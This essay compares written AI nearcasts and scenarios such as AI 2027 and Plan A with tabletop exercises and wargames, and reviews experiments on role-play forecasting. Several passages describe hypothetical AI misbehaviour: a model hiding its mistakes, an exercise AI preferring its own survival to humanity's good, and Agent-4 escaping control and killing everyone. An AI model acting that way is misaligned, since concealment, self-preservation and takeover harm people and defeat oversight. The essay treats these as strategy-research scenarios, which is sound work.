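# Tabletop exercises and wargames on near-term AGI, and what they add to written nearcasts

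## What nearcasts and exercises are, and how they are related

A nearcast answers strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that the technology arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, for example by automating most research. Nearcasts are written work, usually by one person or a few. In tabletop exercises and wargames, a group of people takes up much the same questions by playing presidents, company heads, officials or the AI itself and deciding, over a few hours, what each would do as events unfold. The author of a nearcast has to decide what every actor would do, whereas in many exercises each actor has its own player.

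### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed the term in August 2022. He thought AI might make this the most important century in history, but he could name few actions that would clearly help, because much of what helps under one theory of AI's development does harm under another. For example, helping a careful company move faster makes sense if the main danger is that a careless one will build advanced AI first, but makes things worse if the main danger is building it too quickly. It is hard to decide between such theories when advanced AI may be decades away, in a world nobody can describe.

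Karnofsky borrowed a way around this from election forecasting. The website FiveThirtyEight used to publish a "Now-Cast", an estimate of who would win if the vote took place that day, which is easier to judge than the eventual result. Karnofsky asked what people should do if transformative AI arrived in a world that had changed little, for instance because companies built it soon, using roughly their existing methods. He thought that imagining it arriving today went too far.

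Karnofsky claimed three benefits for nearcasts, all of which he called speculative. First, a nearcast gives later thinking a starting point, because once people have an answer for a world like the present one, they can ask which expected differences would change it. Second, it directs effort to the most urgent cases, those in which transformative AI arrives within a few years. In these cases, the assumption that the world will resemble today's is closest to true, and people have the least time to work out a response as events unfold. Third, people can make new nearcasts over time and see how the advice changes, which provides a kind of feedback. Karnofsky would not call this feedback good, but he argued that AI strategy has hardly any other. However, a changed answer shows only that the world or the author's views have changed, not whether either answer was right.

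Karnofsky's main reservation about nearcasting was that people are arguably quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. Most of the best human knowledge rests on observation and experiment, and a nearcast can use neither for the events it describes. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later on. For example, he noted that assuming transformative AI is a year away while the world still looks ordinary implies faster change than he actually expected. He defended the practice by arguing that the failures of past futurists prove little, because they rarely did what good forecasters now do, such as putting numerical probabilities on their predictions. This weakens the case against nearcasting but adds little to the case for it.

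Readers still have to judge which parts of a scenario are reliable. Karnofsky compared the rise in average temperature over some decades, which people can predict, with rain on a given day a few weeks ahead, which they can't. He put more trust in predictions of what a technology will make possible than in predictions of which products people will take up or how they will live. Predicting what a president or a chief executive will do in a crisis seems much more like predicting the rain, and the designers of exercises claim an advantage on questions of that kind.

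### The parts of an exercise

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes a format whose main parts recur in later exercises. Each player takes a role with goals and tries to bring about a world that suits those goals, within real-world limits. To keep play realistic but not overly cautious, the designers suggested that about one action in ten should be one the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening. A game lasts four to eight turns, each representing a year or two. Each turn, players negotiate and then commit to actions, some public and some private. The facilitator, who runs the session, then decides the results, which is called adjudication, and announces the new state of the world. Facilitators sometimes use a random number to help them decide.

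In the debrief that follows, the facilitator reveals whatever was hidden, the players judge how well their roles achieved their goals, and anyone who thinks a ruling was wrong can object. Avin and colleagues regard this stage as crucial because players can challenge the facilitator, who otherwise uses their own view of the world to decide everything not settled by dice.

Chance can enter in other places too. In an exercise that Steven Adler describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), a dozen people played half-hour rounds, each representing a few months, and Adler played the AI. A dice roll at the start determined the AI's values, and the result was a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If forced to choose between its own survival and the good of humanity, it was to choose survival.

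People use the names for these events loosely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) sorts games mostly by length and labour. A "decision game" takes an hour or two and often needs no adjudication, because the players' answers prompt discussion but don't change the story. A tabletop exercise takes longer, and a single facilitator can often adjudicate it. A full-scale wargame can last a week and take a year to plan, with a "white cell" of neutral people whose only job is to adjudicate.

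A more important difference for the study of AI strategy is whether one player's choice changes what another player faces. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on exercises from the research organisation RAND in which all the players advise the US President as one group, and the bad news in the second turn arrives whatever they recommended in the first. In Intelligence Rising, a game that Avin and others developed, rival teams commit to their moves without seeing each other's. Both are called tabletop exercises. "Wargame" fits best where opposing players make decisions that change what happens next, whether or not the scenario involves a war.

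To illustrate the difference, suppose a company called Northgate has a model that can do most of its researchers' work. Its safety team has found signs that the model hides its mistakes, and the chief executive can release the model now or hold it back for six months.

In the discussion version of the exercise, eight people play Northgate's leadership. In the first turn, they review the evidence and decide to delay the release. In the second, the facilitator hands out a card with the news that a competitor, Calder, has released a similar model and that a newspaper has the safety team's memo. They would have received the same card if they had chosen to release. The group decides how to respond, then discusses whether it chose well. The organisers learn what these participants worried about and what they wished they had known.

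The wargame version also has a player for Calder, whose private aim is to overtake Northgate before a funding round, and one for the US national security adviser, who wants no public surprises. In the first turn, Northgate's chief executive asks Calder's to join in a six-month delay. Calder's agrees, then writes on a private slip that Calder will launch two months earlier than planned. The adviser has heard that the companies are talking and demands access to both models. The facilitator reads the slips, rolls a die to see whether the memo leaks (it doesn't), and announces what the public can see. The second turn opens with Calder's model on sale and officials in Northgate's offices, and Northgate's chief executive has to decide again whether to wait. In the debrief, the Calder player explains that the request revealed that Northgate's model was in trouble, since nobody proposes a delay otherwise.

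An author working alone could have thought of that, but would also have had to decide what Northgate and the White House did, whereas the person playing Calder could focus on Calder. Karnofsky's nearcast assumes that its imaginary company can delay for 6 to 24 months without a rival deploying something similar. In a wargame, the rival's player decides whether that assumption holds. However, each run gives only one story, and a different person playing Calder might have kept the promise.

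### The order of events

Role-play about AI is older than the nearcasts. In July 2017 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried out an AI strategy role-play with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. It had three players and "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's page on the game that followed. Free-form games began in 2018. By the end of 2019 Avin and colleagues had held more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each, and were giving the game fixed rules. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, published a written scenario of AI's next five years. In March 2022 Ryan Blough's *Wargaming AGI development* proposed wargames about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Karnofsky published his first nearcast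 five months later.

Kokotajlo also moved into games. In *The Treacherous Turn is finished* (2023) he announced a role-playing game, begun as a project he had mentored, in which the players jointly act as a misaligned AI. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, which in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario that drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. (The organisation's *About Us* page says that "more than a dozen" informed the text and that over 30 were run in all.) RAND was running its AGI crisis exercises by the spring of 2025, and its *“Day After” AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. The format has also reached people outside AI policy. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes a session in Warsaw in September 2025 for 19 leaders of the animal movement. Early in 2026 about 40 people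 in Berkeley tried out The Endgame, a three-round game that its designer, D. Scott Phoenix, was about to present to AI executives, according to a participant's account in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* (2026).

### Whether exercises grew out of nearcasting

Intelligence Rising's free-form games began four years before Karnofsky's post on nearcasting, so they can't have been adapted from it. Later designers could have borrowed from him, but they attribute their methods to other sources.

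Avin and colleagues trace their game to the Prussian wargames of the late 18th century and to role-play in business, medicine and politics. Following the policy scholar Edward Parson, they say role-play is worthwhile when outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, nobody knows the full range of options, and many complex organisations may have to work together. Smith and colleagues credit RAND's "Day After" method. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) had used it for the US Air Force in *“The Day After...” Study*. They gave teams scenarios in which someone had used nuclear weapons and asked them for a policy. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* reports that the method was reused for a crisis involving attacks on information systems. A forum post from the autumn of 2024, *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, took as its model five exercises in which the Brennan Center,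 a US legal institute, had 175 participants act out an authoritarian presidency. The ideas for improving The Endgame come from board games and from "megagames", role-playing games for large crowds.

The AI Futures Project is the group most likely to have drawn on Karnofsky's nearcasts, since its staff both write scenarios and run exercises, but it compares its work to military planning. *AI 2027* compares itself to the US armed forces' gaming of a war over Taiwan, and the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) compares a detailed policy scenario to a general's invasion plan. The *About Us* page includes Karnofsky in a long list of people who reviewed the text of *AI 2027*, but reviewing a draft is weak evidence of influence, and Kokotajlo's first scenario predates the nearcasts by a year. There is also no sign of influence in the other direction. Karnofsky started from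 election now-casts and from a written analysis by Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague, of how AI might take over.

Credits are imperfect evidence of influence, because many of these people read the same forums and a way of thinking can spread without anyone citing it. Still, nearcasts and exercises seem to be related by a shared way of reasoning, and no one has documented that one developed from the other.

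Nearcasting has several parts, and not every exercise has all of them. One is to start close to the present and assume that the rest of the world stays much the same. RAND's exercises do this most strictly. Smith and colleagues set the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and tell participants to assume that technology and geopolitics have not changed significantly, except where the scenario specifies a change. This is almost exactly Karnofsky's assumption, though they chose the short horizon because AI improves so quickly. The AI Futures Project starts its exercise in April 2027 of its own scenario, which its staff call the last period that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. Intelligence Rising moves away from the present much sooner. Each round covers two years, and games often reach 10 to 14 years ahead. One of the early free-form games ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and China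 preparing to found a small city on Mars.

Nearcasts and exercises also both require somebody to say what happens next. *AI 2027* reports that writing the scenario and running the exercises forced its writers to be much more concrete than people usually are in discussion. Both practices also involve repetition, but for different purposes. Karnofsky wanted new nearcasts as the world changed. RAND ran one scenario four times within two months with different participants, which tests how much the response depends on who takes part but shows little about change over time.

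The two practices differ in where the other actors' choices come from. The AI Futures Project values its exercise for producing scenarios that are "roughly in equilibrium", meaning that no actor has passed up a move that would plainly serve it better. It attributes this to each participant following the incentives of the assigned role, which works only as far as participants know what those incentives are. Avin and colleagues found that many of their players had at least some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but much less idea of this for a technology chief executive or the head of an AI laboratory.

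## How written nearcasts and scenarios decide what each actor does

In a written scenario, some actors do what the author thinks they should do, and others do what the author expects them to do. Karnofsky recommends what his main actors should do but says little about how anyone else would react. Later scenario writers have tried harder to predict everyone's behaviour, and one group has used these predictions to test policies.

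### Magma, its competitors and IAIA

Karnofsky's series follows a fictional company called Magma, a name he took from Cotra's analysis. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within a year, using methods like today's. Building it carries what Karnofsky calls "action risk", because the AI may be misaligned and take control from people. Holding back carries "inaction risk", because a less careful company may build something just as dangerous.

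The size of the inaction risk depends on Magma's competitors, and Karnofsky settles their behaviour by assuming that Magma can delay for 6 to 24 months without being overtaken. He suggests that Magma might be well ahead in money, talent or algorithms, or that its closest competitors might be about as cautious as it is. He doesn't choose between these explanations, though a cautious competitor might welcome a joint delay, while one that is merely behind might use the time to catch up.

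*Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022) adds a second main character, IAIA, a hypothetical International AI Agency. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to an agency backed by a treaty. It tracks projects that might produce transformative AI and tries to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. Its power comes mostly from its reputation. It employs leading experts, and governments generally think they should follow its recommendations. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and IAIA both do what is best for humanity, and that each believes this of the other.

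He divides the story into three phases and adds emergency measures in case the first two go badly. In the table below, "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever steals them has the model.

| Stage | Magma's choices | IAIA's choices | What Karnofsky assumes or hopes about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: no AI is yet both transformative and reliably aligned | Work on alignment, protect the weights, seek deals with other companies, share evidence about the risks | Monitor companies, promote good security, spread safety findings | No competitor deploys a comparable system for 6 to 24 months |
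| Phase 2: Magma has such an AI, but others may still deploy a dangerous one | Deploy it for defence, make alignment methods cheaper and share them, stay ahead in capability | Use Magma's systems to track and counter dangerous projects | People prefer systems they see as safe, which helps careful companies stay ahead |
| Emergency: Phase 1 or 2 is failing | Support IAIA and lobby governments | Urge governments to suppress dangerous AI, by force if necessary | Governments act on the advice and do not start racing |
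| Phase 3: the risk from misaligned AI is very low | Help people become more capable and more concerned for others | The same | Many actors use aligned AI, and some may try to seize power with it |

Karnofsky called the relationship between Magma and IAIA "relatively rosy" and said he had chosen it to bring out as many strategies as possible. With less trust, Magma might avoid IAIA, and IAIA might work against Magma. He also noted that warning governments could backfire if they responded by deploying their most advanced systems before their rivals could. His emergency measures depend on governments not doing this, but he said only that whoever approaches governments should know how to do it well.

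The deals with other companies raise a similar problem. Karnofsky thought that mergers, shared research or shares in Magma might give competitors a reason to cooperate. A commenter on *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* replied that it would help to know why companies race. The commenter doubted that any laboratory knew what it would do with great power, or would use it better than a rival, and added that a company that sees no safety problem won't slow down for safety. Which deals a competitor would accept depends on why it is racing and whether it sees a safety problem, and the nearcast doesn't describe any competitor in enough detail to tell.

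Karnofsky was asking what Magma and IAIA should do, so it was reasonable to treat everyone else's behavior as fixed. But his answer depends on his assumption about how long Magma could safely delay. If it could wait only two months, it would have little time for the work of Phase 1. In *AI 2040* (2026), the AI Futures Project does not expect the leading company to have much of a lead, or to slow down on its own to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If that is right, a real Magma would be in a much worse position than Karnofsky's.

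### Scenarios written forwards

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) observed that authors usually write stories by choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, whereas real events don't unfold toward a chosen ending. He instead wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. He wanted a path plausible enough that he knew of no equally detailed alternative that was clearly more likely.

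This method makes it harder for the author to fit people's choices to a preferred ending, but it adds no new information about what they would choose. At many points in *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo kept a step that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. He expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly, and he challenged anyone who would hold that against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate scenario they had written in 2021. That is a fair reply to critics, but it doesn't help readers judge which steps to trust.

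The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* in much the same way. Its writers started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started over, many times. They say they were aiming for predictive accuracy, not recommending the events they described. Unlike Magma, none of the actors in the story simply follows the author's advice.

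In AI 2027, the fictional OpenBrain is the leading American company, 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors. It concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research because it wants to beat both China and its American rivals. AI 2027 gives China's General Secretary personal preferences as well as interests. He prefers factories to software companies, which he distrusts, so he puts off a big investment in AI until hawks in the Communist Party convince him in mid-2026 that he can't ignore the race. He then starts to nationalise AI research, and almost half of China's computing power for AI ends up with a group led by one company, DeepCent. The reasoning is easy to follow, but it depends on the writers' guess that he distrusts software companies. Without that distrust, he might have moved a year earlier.

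In the AI 2027 scenario, as Scott Alexander, one of its writers, summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, China steals the weights of the leading American AI and the US government turns AI companies into something like defence contractors. The arms race leads both countries to cut corners on safety.

The story then splits over a decision about Agent-4, an AI that speeds up OpenBrain's research fiftyfold but may be misaligned. If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it may lose control of it, but if it shuts Agent-4 down, it loses its two-month lead over DeepCent. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model, and outside researchers help make that model's successors safe. A small committee of executives and officials ends up controlling an aligned superintelligence, an AI that outperforms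 the best human experts at virtually everything.

The writers reached the race ending by following events forwards. They later added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. By Kokotajlo's description of how stories usually work, the slowdown ending is at least partly written backwards from its outcome, so it deserves less weight than the race ending as a prediction of what OpenBrain's leaders would do.

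OpenBrain faces a much harsher dilemma than Magma, largely because it leads DeepCent by only two months, while Magma leads its rivals by 6 to 24. Karnofsky chose his figure to give Magma room to act, and the AI Futures Project estimated its own. Neither got its figure by watching a rival decide how hard to try to catch up.

### Scenario scrutiny

While working on its next scenario, the AI Futures Project proposed that people who recommend AI policies should test them by writing scenarios too. In this test, called scenario scrutiny, someone tries to write a plausible, detailed story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. If nobody can write such a story, the policy is probably flawed.

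Asking what happens next helps test plans that stop at a slogan. One of the group's examples is the aim of beating China to AGI. It quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. The country could hack Chinese projects, threaten air strikes, license its AI to China or just enjoy the economic growth, and a plan to "win the race" doesn't specify which. Another example is a law that makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Such a law might have prevented some risky releases early in *AI 2027*, but it doesn't help OpenBrain's executives when they must choose between trusting Agent-4 and losing to DeepCent. The group accepts that a liability law could still be worthwhile as part of a larger plan, or in a future where the main danger is criminals misusing AI.

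A scenario is in equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium, in economics) if no actor could do better by acting differently, given its constraints and what the others are doing. Asking whether a scenario is in equilibrium is meant to help authors notice when they have let a rival pass up an obvious advantage. For example, countries that sign an agreement on AI safety are probably also looking for ways out of it.

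The group found a gap of this kind in its own draft. It wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had a "superhuman coder", an AI better at programming than people are. Then the writers realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to check that both sides were complying, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added a programme earlier in the story to build it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the US government's crash programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. The change also affected their advice for the present, because work on the technology has to start well before governments want to use it.

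A made-up example shows why verification matters so much. Suppose two countries each get 3 if both keep a pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. When neither can check on the other, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so the pause collapses. If each can spot cheating at once and start racing too, a cheater gets 1 instead of 3, so keeping the pause is the better choice.

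However, a world in which both countries race from the start is also in equilibrium, because neither gains by stopping alone. An author who wants the pause therefore has to explain how the two countries move from racing to pausing, and the equilibrium question doesn't help with that. Asking it revealed a missing tool, which a careful author can find alone, but it can't show that Chinese leaders would sign once the tool existed.

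### The deal in Plan A

The finished scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out on 9 July 2026. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. The group presents the deal as a recommendation and its consequences as predictions.

Alexander, who wrote a little of the Plan A scenario, explains how its actors behave in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America "makes only good choices", while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when they have reason to. The US government therefore does what the authors recommend, as Magma does. China, unlike IAIA, cooperates only if the authors give it reasons to.

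The authors think China would agree because it shares some American worries about AI and is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. They also assume that each side will cheat as much as it can. Under the deal, the two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that China would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage if it hid the remaining 1.5% and used them for a secret military project. The deal has to achieve its purpose before such a project could succeed, which is one reason the plan can't go on indefinitely.

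The authors also planned for the possibility that a country would openly abandon the deal. As the critique *What Plan A Cannot Verify* explains, each country's newest computers are located where the other can reach them, so a country that left the deal would lose the advantage it hoped to gain. The critique objects that people have to interpret the evidence inspections produce. When the chip count is wrong, someone must decide whether the cause is bad bookkeeping or a secret project, and an official who fears the deal will collapse has a motive to blame bookkeeping.

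The figures are less firm than they look. Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that many team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. He also discussed an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who compared the plan's growing stock of chips to dry tinder. The rules keep most of this computing power away from the research that would speed up AI most, but if the deal broke down, the owners could quickly redirect it, and a later breakdown would leave them more to redirect. Larsen suggested a version of the plan that limits the number of chips instead, which he thought would also be easier to enforce.

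In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman raised a more basic objection to the treatment of the United States. He argued that authors can't claim to stress-test a policy while assuming the political change it depends on. He noted that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and that their own analysis puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. These numbers don't contradict the authors, who never claimed that the deal was likely. But Friedman is right that the scenario assumes a determined American government that wants the deal. It can show whether the deal might hold under such a government, but not how one would come about.

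Larsen defends the scenario by arguing that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth, so the rival plans may have just as many undiscovered problems. This is a good reason to write more scenarios, but it only weakly supports believing this one.

### Admitted costs, and leaders who ignore their interests

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that scenario scrutiny has drawbacks. Adding detail can make a writer more confident while they remain confused about whatever the story skips over. The group calls this illusory confidence and hopes outside reviewers will catch some of it. A story also follows only one path. Writing that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability" would be awkward, so likely and unlikely events look the same on the page, and readers may argue over details that don't matter.

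The group considers anchoring, or relying too much on the path one has written, perhaps the biggest risk. Psychologists have found that people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, and people who have spent months on a scenario can imagine it more easily than most. The group's remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting points and to prefer policies that would work in several of them.

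It is hard to develop alternative scenarios in equal detail. *AI 2040* also describes four other ways the United States might respond, including Plan S, an indefinite halt to the development of more capable AI. In an online discussion, an author at the AI Futures Project said that Plan S might even be better than Plan A, but that the alternatives got less detail than Plan A and their stories trail off without a definite ending. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) spread their effort more widely in *Advanced AI*, which has five scenarios, including one where AI's capabilities stop improving. They chose the five by consulting experts and systematically combining the main uncertainties.

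Writing more scenarios doesn't help if the actors in all of them are too sensible. A reader of the scenario scrutiny essay objected that the equilibrium question fails for leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seemed to the reader to follow ego or whim rather than national interest. The reader was sure that if Xi Jinping insulted Trump's progress on AGI on national television, US policy would change even though neither country's incentives had.

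The essay partly anticipates this. It allows that actors may fail to serve their own interests because they can't coordinate, don't know enough or haven't considered every option, and it asks authors to give the reason for each such failure. The General Secretary's distrust of software companies is one such reason. But this rule applies only after an author has decided to include a failure. It gives no way to predict which leader will fail, or when, and an author who stops using self-interest as a guide has to rely on a personal impression of the leader's character.

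Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, thought the scenario left out an important move, a government takeover of the AI companies. The companies are unpopular, US law already gives the government strong powers over industry, and candidates in the scenario compete to offer dramatic policies on AI. The reader argued that a politician doesn't need to understand superintelligence to want a takeover, because it would appeal to voters more than any other proposal.

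Larsen had said the authors were especially uncertain about the scenario's treatment of US domestic governance, because it is a social and political question and further outside their expertise. The equilibrium question can't correct for that, because an author can only check the moves that come to mind. If the reader is right, the team missed this move despite working on the scenario for a year and drawing on tabletop exercises as well as its own reasoning.

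## Experiments comparing role-play with solitary judgement

The economist Thomas Schelling, who took part in crisis games for US officials in the early 1960s, had an explanation for the kind of oversight that reader suspected. He argued in a 1987 essay, quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *Thomas Schelling* (2020), that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He called this an impossibility theorem.

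Taken literally, the theorem is almost a truism, since anything on such a list has already occurred to the person writing it. It matters because other people can supply the ideas that person missed. In a game, the player for a rival power has different aims and may distrust a message that its sender thought was clear. When that player makes an unexpected move, everyone else has to respond. Schelling saw other merits in games, such as letting officials try out policies they wouldn't yet propose seriously. But he thought games could produce insights that analysis, reflection and discussion could not because other players contribute ideas that no one participant would have had.

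The theorem doesn't support extending that claim to discussion. The reader who thought of a government takeover of the AI companies was commenting on an announcement, not playing a president. A second person can supply an idea the first one missed without playing a role, and players who all think alike may all miss it.

Schelling's own games show both possibilities. In a WGBH interview, he described a game in which American, British, French and German players tried out a new crisis procedure, with their governments agreeing in advance what to do at each of three stages. After two and a half days, everyone concluded that the procedure had mainly led them to argue about which stage they were in instead of what to do next. Magma and IAIA could similarly argue about which of Karnofsky's phases they were in.

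Schelling had also expected players to be easy to push to the brink of nuclear war, but they were not, even when the organisers fed both sides misinformation to make them more aggressive. He thought senior US officials were too cautious to be reckless even in a game, and that they assumed the Soviets were just as cautious. If Soviet leaders were less cautious than that, the games would not have revealed it.

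### Role-play against judgement and game theory

Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives role-play the managers of the companies in a new wholesale market. The executives ignored the results because the behaviour in the game was so unlike what they expected of the real market. One of the company's managers later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future". Green (2002) told this story in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* and then tested whether role-play predicts real decisions better than other methods.

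Green used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' pay dispute and a steel company's investment decision. Participants read a description of a conflict and chose the decision they thought most likely from a list. He compared three groups:

- 290 people, many of them students, made 207 forecasts using their own judgement. Some worked alone, and others discussed the problem in pairs first.
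- 21 game theorists made 99 forecasts. Green had emailed 558 addresses to find them and told them he was testing game theory.
- 933 people, again mostly students, made 158 forecasts by role-playing.

Each role-player read a description of one role before reading about the conflict. The players then met in groups, with one person for each role, and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. In the two conflicts Green ran himself, this usually took between half an hour and an hour. The group's decision counted as its forecast.

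The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the people using their own judgement 28%. Random picks from the lists would have been right 27% of the time. These averages weight each conflict equally, however many people worked on it.

Other researchers suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. Green defended his conclusion in a reply, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), and later tested the suggestion. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts of types that game theorists had chosen to study. The game theorists did better on these than before, getting 39% right, but the role-players got 63%. The table combines the new conflicts with five of the original six.

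| Conflict | What the parties had to settle | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | Whether the Dutch government would meet artists' demands for support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| 55% pay plan | Whether American football players would strike over revenue, and for how long | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Distribution channel | Whether supermarkets would sell a manufacturer's appliances | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
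| Telco takeover | Whether one US telephone company would buy another, and on whose terms | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Zenith investment | Whether a steel company would buy new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Personal grievance | The pay grade of a long-serving employee | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Water dispute | Whether Iraq would attack Syria or its dam, or Syria would release more water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
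| Nurses' dispute | A pay settlement after a strike | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The role-players did best in all eight conflicts. If role-play and game theory were equally good, role-players would beat the game theorists in every conflict only about once in 256 tries. In the first three conflicts, people using their own judgement did worse than guessing, so they shared mistaken expectations rather than merely lacking information. For example, almost nobody predicted without role-playing that the Dutch government would give in to the artists, and fewer than a third of the role-players predicted it.

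The comparison is much weaker for any single conflict. The water dispute, in which two military dictatorships massed troops on their border in 1975, is the most similar of the eight conflicts to the international crises in AGI exercises. Nine of ten role-playing groups predicted its outcome, but so did six of the eight game theorists, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

People with an interest in conflicts did not expect these results. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and his collaborator J. Scott Armstrong asked 77 audience members, including academics, students and conflict-management practitioners, how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

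Single role-plays were wrong 38% of the time. When Green combined the role-plays of each conflict into one forecast, he got seven of the eight conflicts right. So even if role-play works as well for AGI exercises as it did for Green, the story from a single run is a poor guide to what would happen. Several runs with different players would be a better guide, if the organisers can tell which runs had the same outcome. Green could do this easily because every group chose from the same list.

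The one conflict Green left out in 2005 was the Panalba case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. Consumers were the other party, but nobody played them. This was the only conflict in which game theorists were right more often than role-players, by 84% to 76%. Green suggested that the directors faced no opponent and acted in their own interest, as economic models assume. Role-play still did far better than unaided judgement, which was right 34% of the time. That is mildly encouraging for exercises like RAND's, in which everyone is on the same side, but it is only one case, and Armstrong had made up some details to make it more extreme.

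### Thinking about a role and playing it

None of this compares role-play with what scenario writers do. A careful writer asks what each actor wants and would do next, which is more than reading a description and picking an answer. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) tested a method much closer to this, which they called "role thinking". They asked people to imagine themselves in the other parties' position, as people in conflicts are often advised to do, and then forecast what the parties had decided.

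The study used nine conflicts and two groups of participants. The experts were 27 Naval postgraduate students, who made 101 forecasts, and the novices were 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour, who made 107. The experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of novices instead played the roles and interacted with each other in the same nine conflicts, 60% of their decisions matched the real ones. *Role Thinking*, the later version of the study, concludes that thinking hard about a situation isn't enough to predict what groups in conflict will decide.

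Avin and colleagues take the failure of role thinking as a reason to use role-play for AI. They argue that one person, however expert, can't work through the interactions of several characters with different goals. This is plausible, but the experiment changed several things at once. Role thinkers had to consider everyone, while role-players had one role each, worked in groups and had to reach a decision. The study doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the gain, or whether a group that discussed the conflict without taking roles would have done nearly as well.

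Some evidence suggests that having only one role matters. Green describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (1995) in which participants estimated a fair judgement in a legal dispute. Before reading identical material, half learned that they would represent the complainant and half that they would represent the defendant. Each group interpreted the material in its own side's favour. Real opponents have this bias, but a lone analyst who tries to be fair to both sides may leave it out. Green's role-players probably had it, because they learned their roles before reading about the dispute.

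Imagination alone is a less likely explanation, since role-players also had to imagine being people they were not. Behavioral Scientist's *Be Mindwise*, which reports on experiments testing how well people read others' emotions and thoughts, warns that putting yourself in the place of someone whose life you don't understand won't make you more accurate and might make you less so. A student playing a steel executive has this problem as much as a student thinking about one, but the student playing the executive also finds out how the finance director responds.

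The role-players may have spent more time on the problem, but Green found no sign that time helped the game theorists. Those who took less than 40 minutes over a forecast were right 34% of the time, compared with 30% for those who took longer. Experience didn't help either. But the AI Futures Project spent a year on Plan A, with outside comments and its own tabletop exercises, and a result about an extra half-hour can't show how much a year of work helps. The experiments give good reason to doubt a quick guess about what a rival would do and weaker reason to doubt a long, researched scenario, even though its author still has to decide alone how China's leaders would react.

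### What changes when the subject is AGI

Green and Armstrong worked together and shared much of their material, which is probably a more serious weakness of these experiments than the small number of conflicts. The role-play results for four of the six conflicts in the 2002 study came from earlier work by Armstrong and his colleagues. A test that used someone else's conflicts, descriptions and lists of options would be stronger. The small number of conflicts is the more obvious weakness, but the gap between role-play and solitary judgement hardly changed when Green tried new conflicts chosen to suit his critics.

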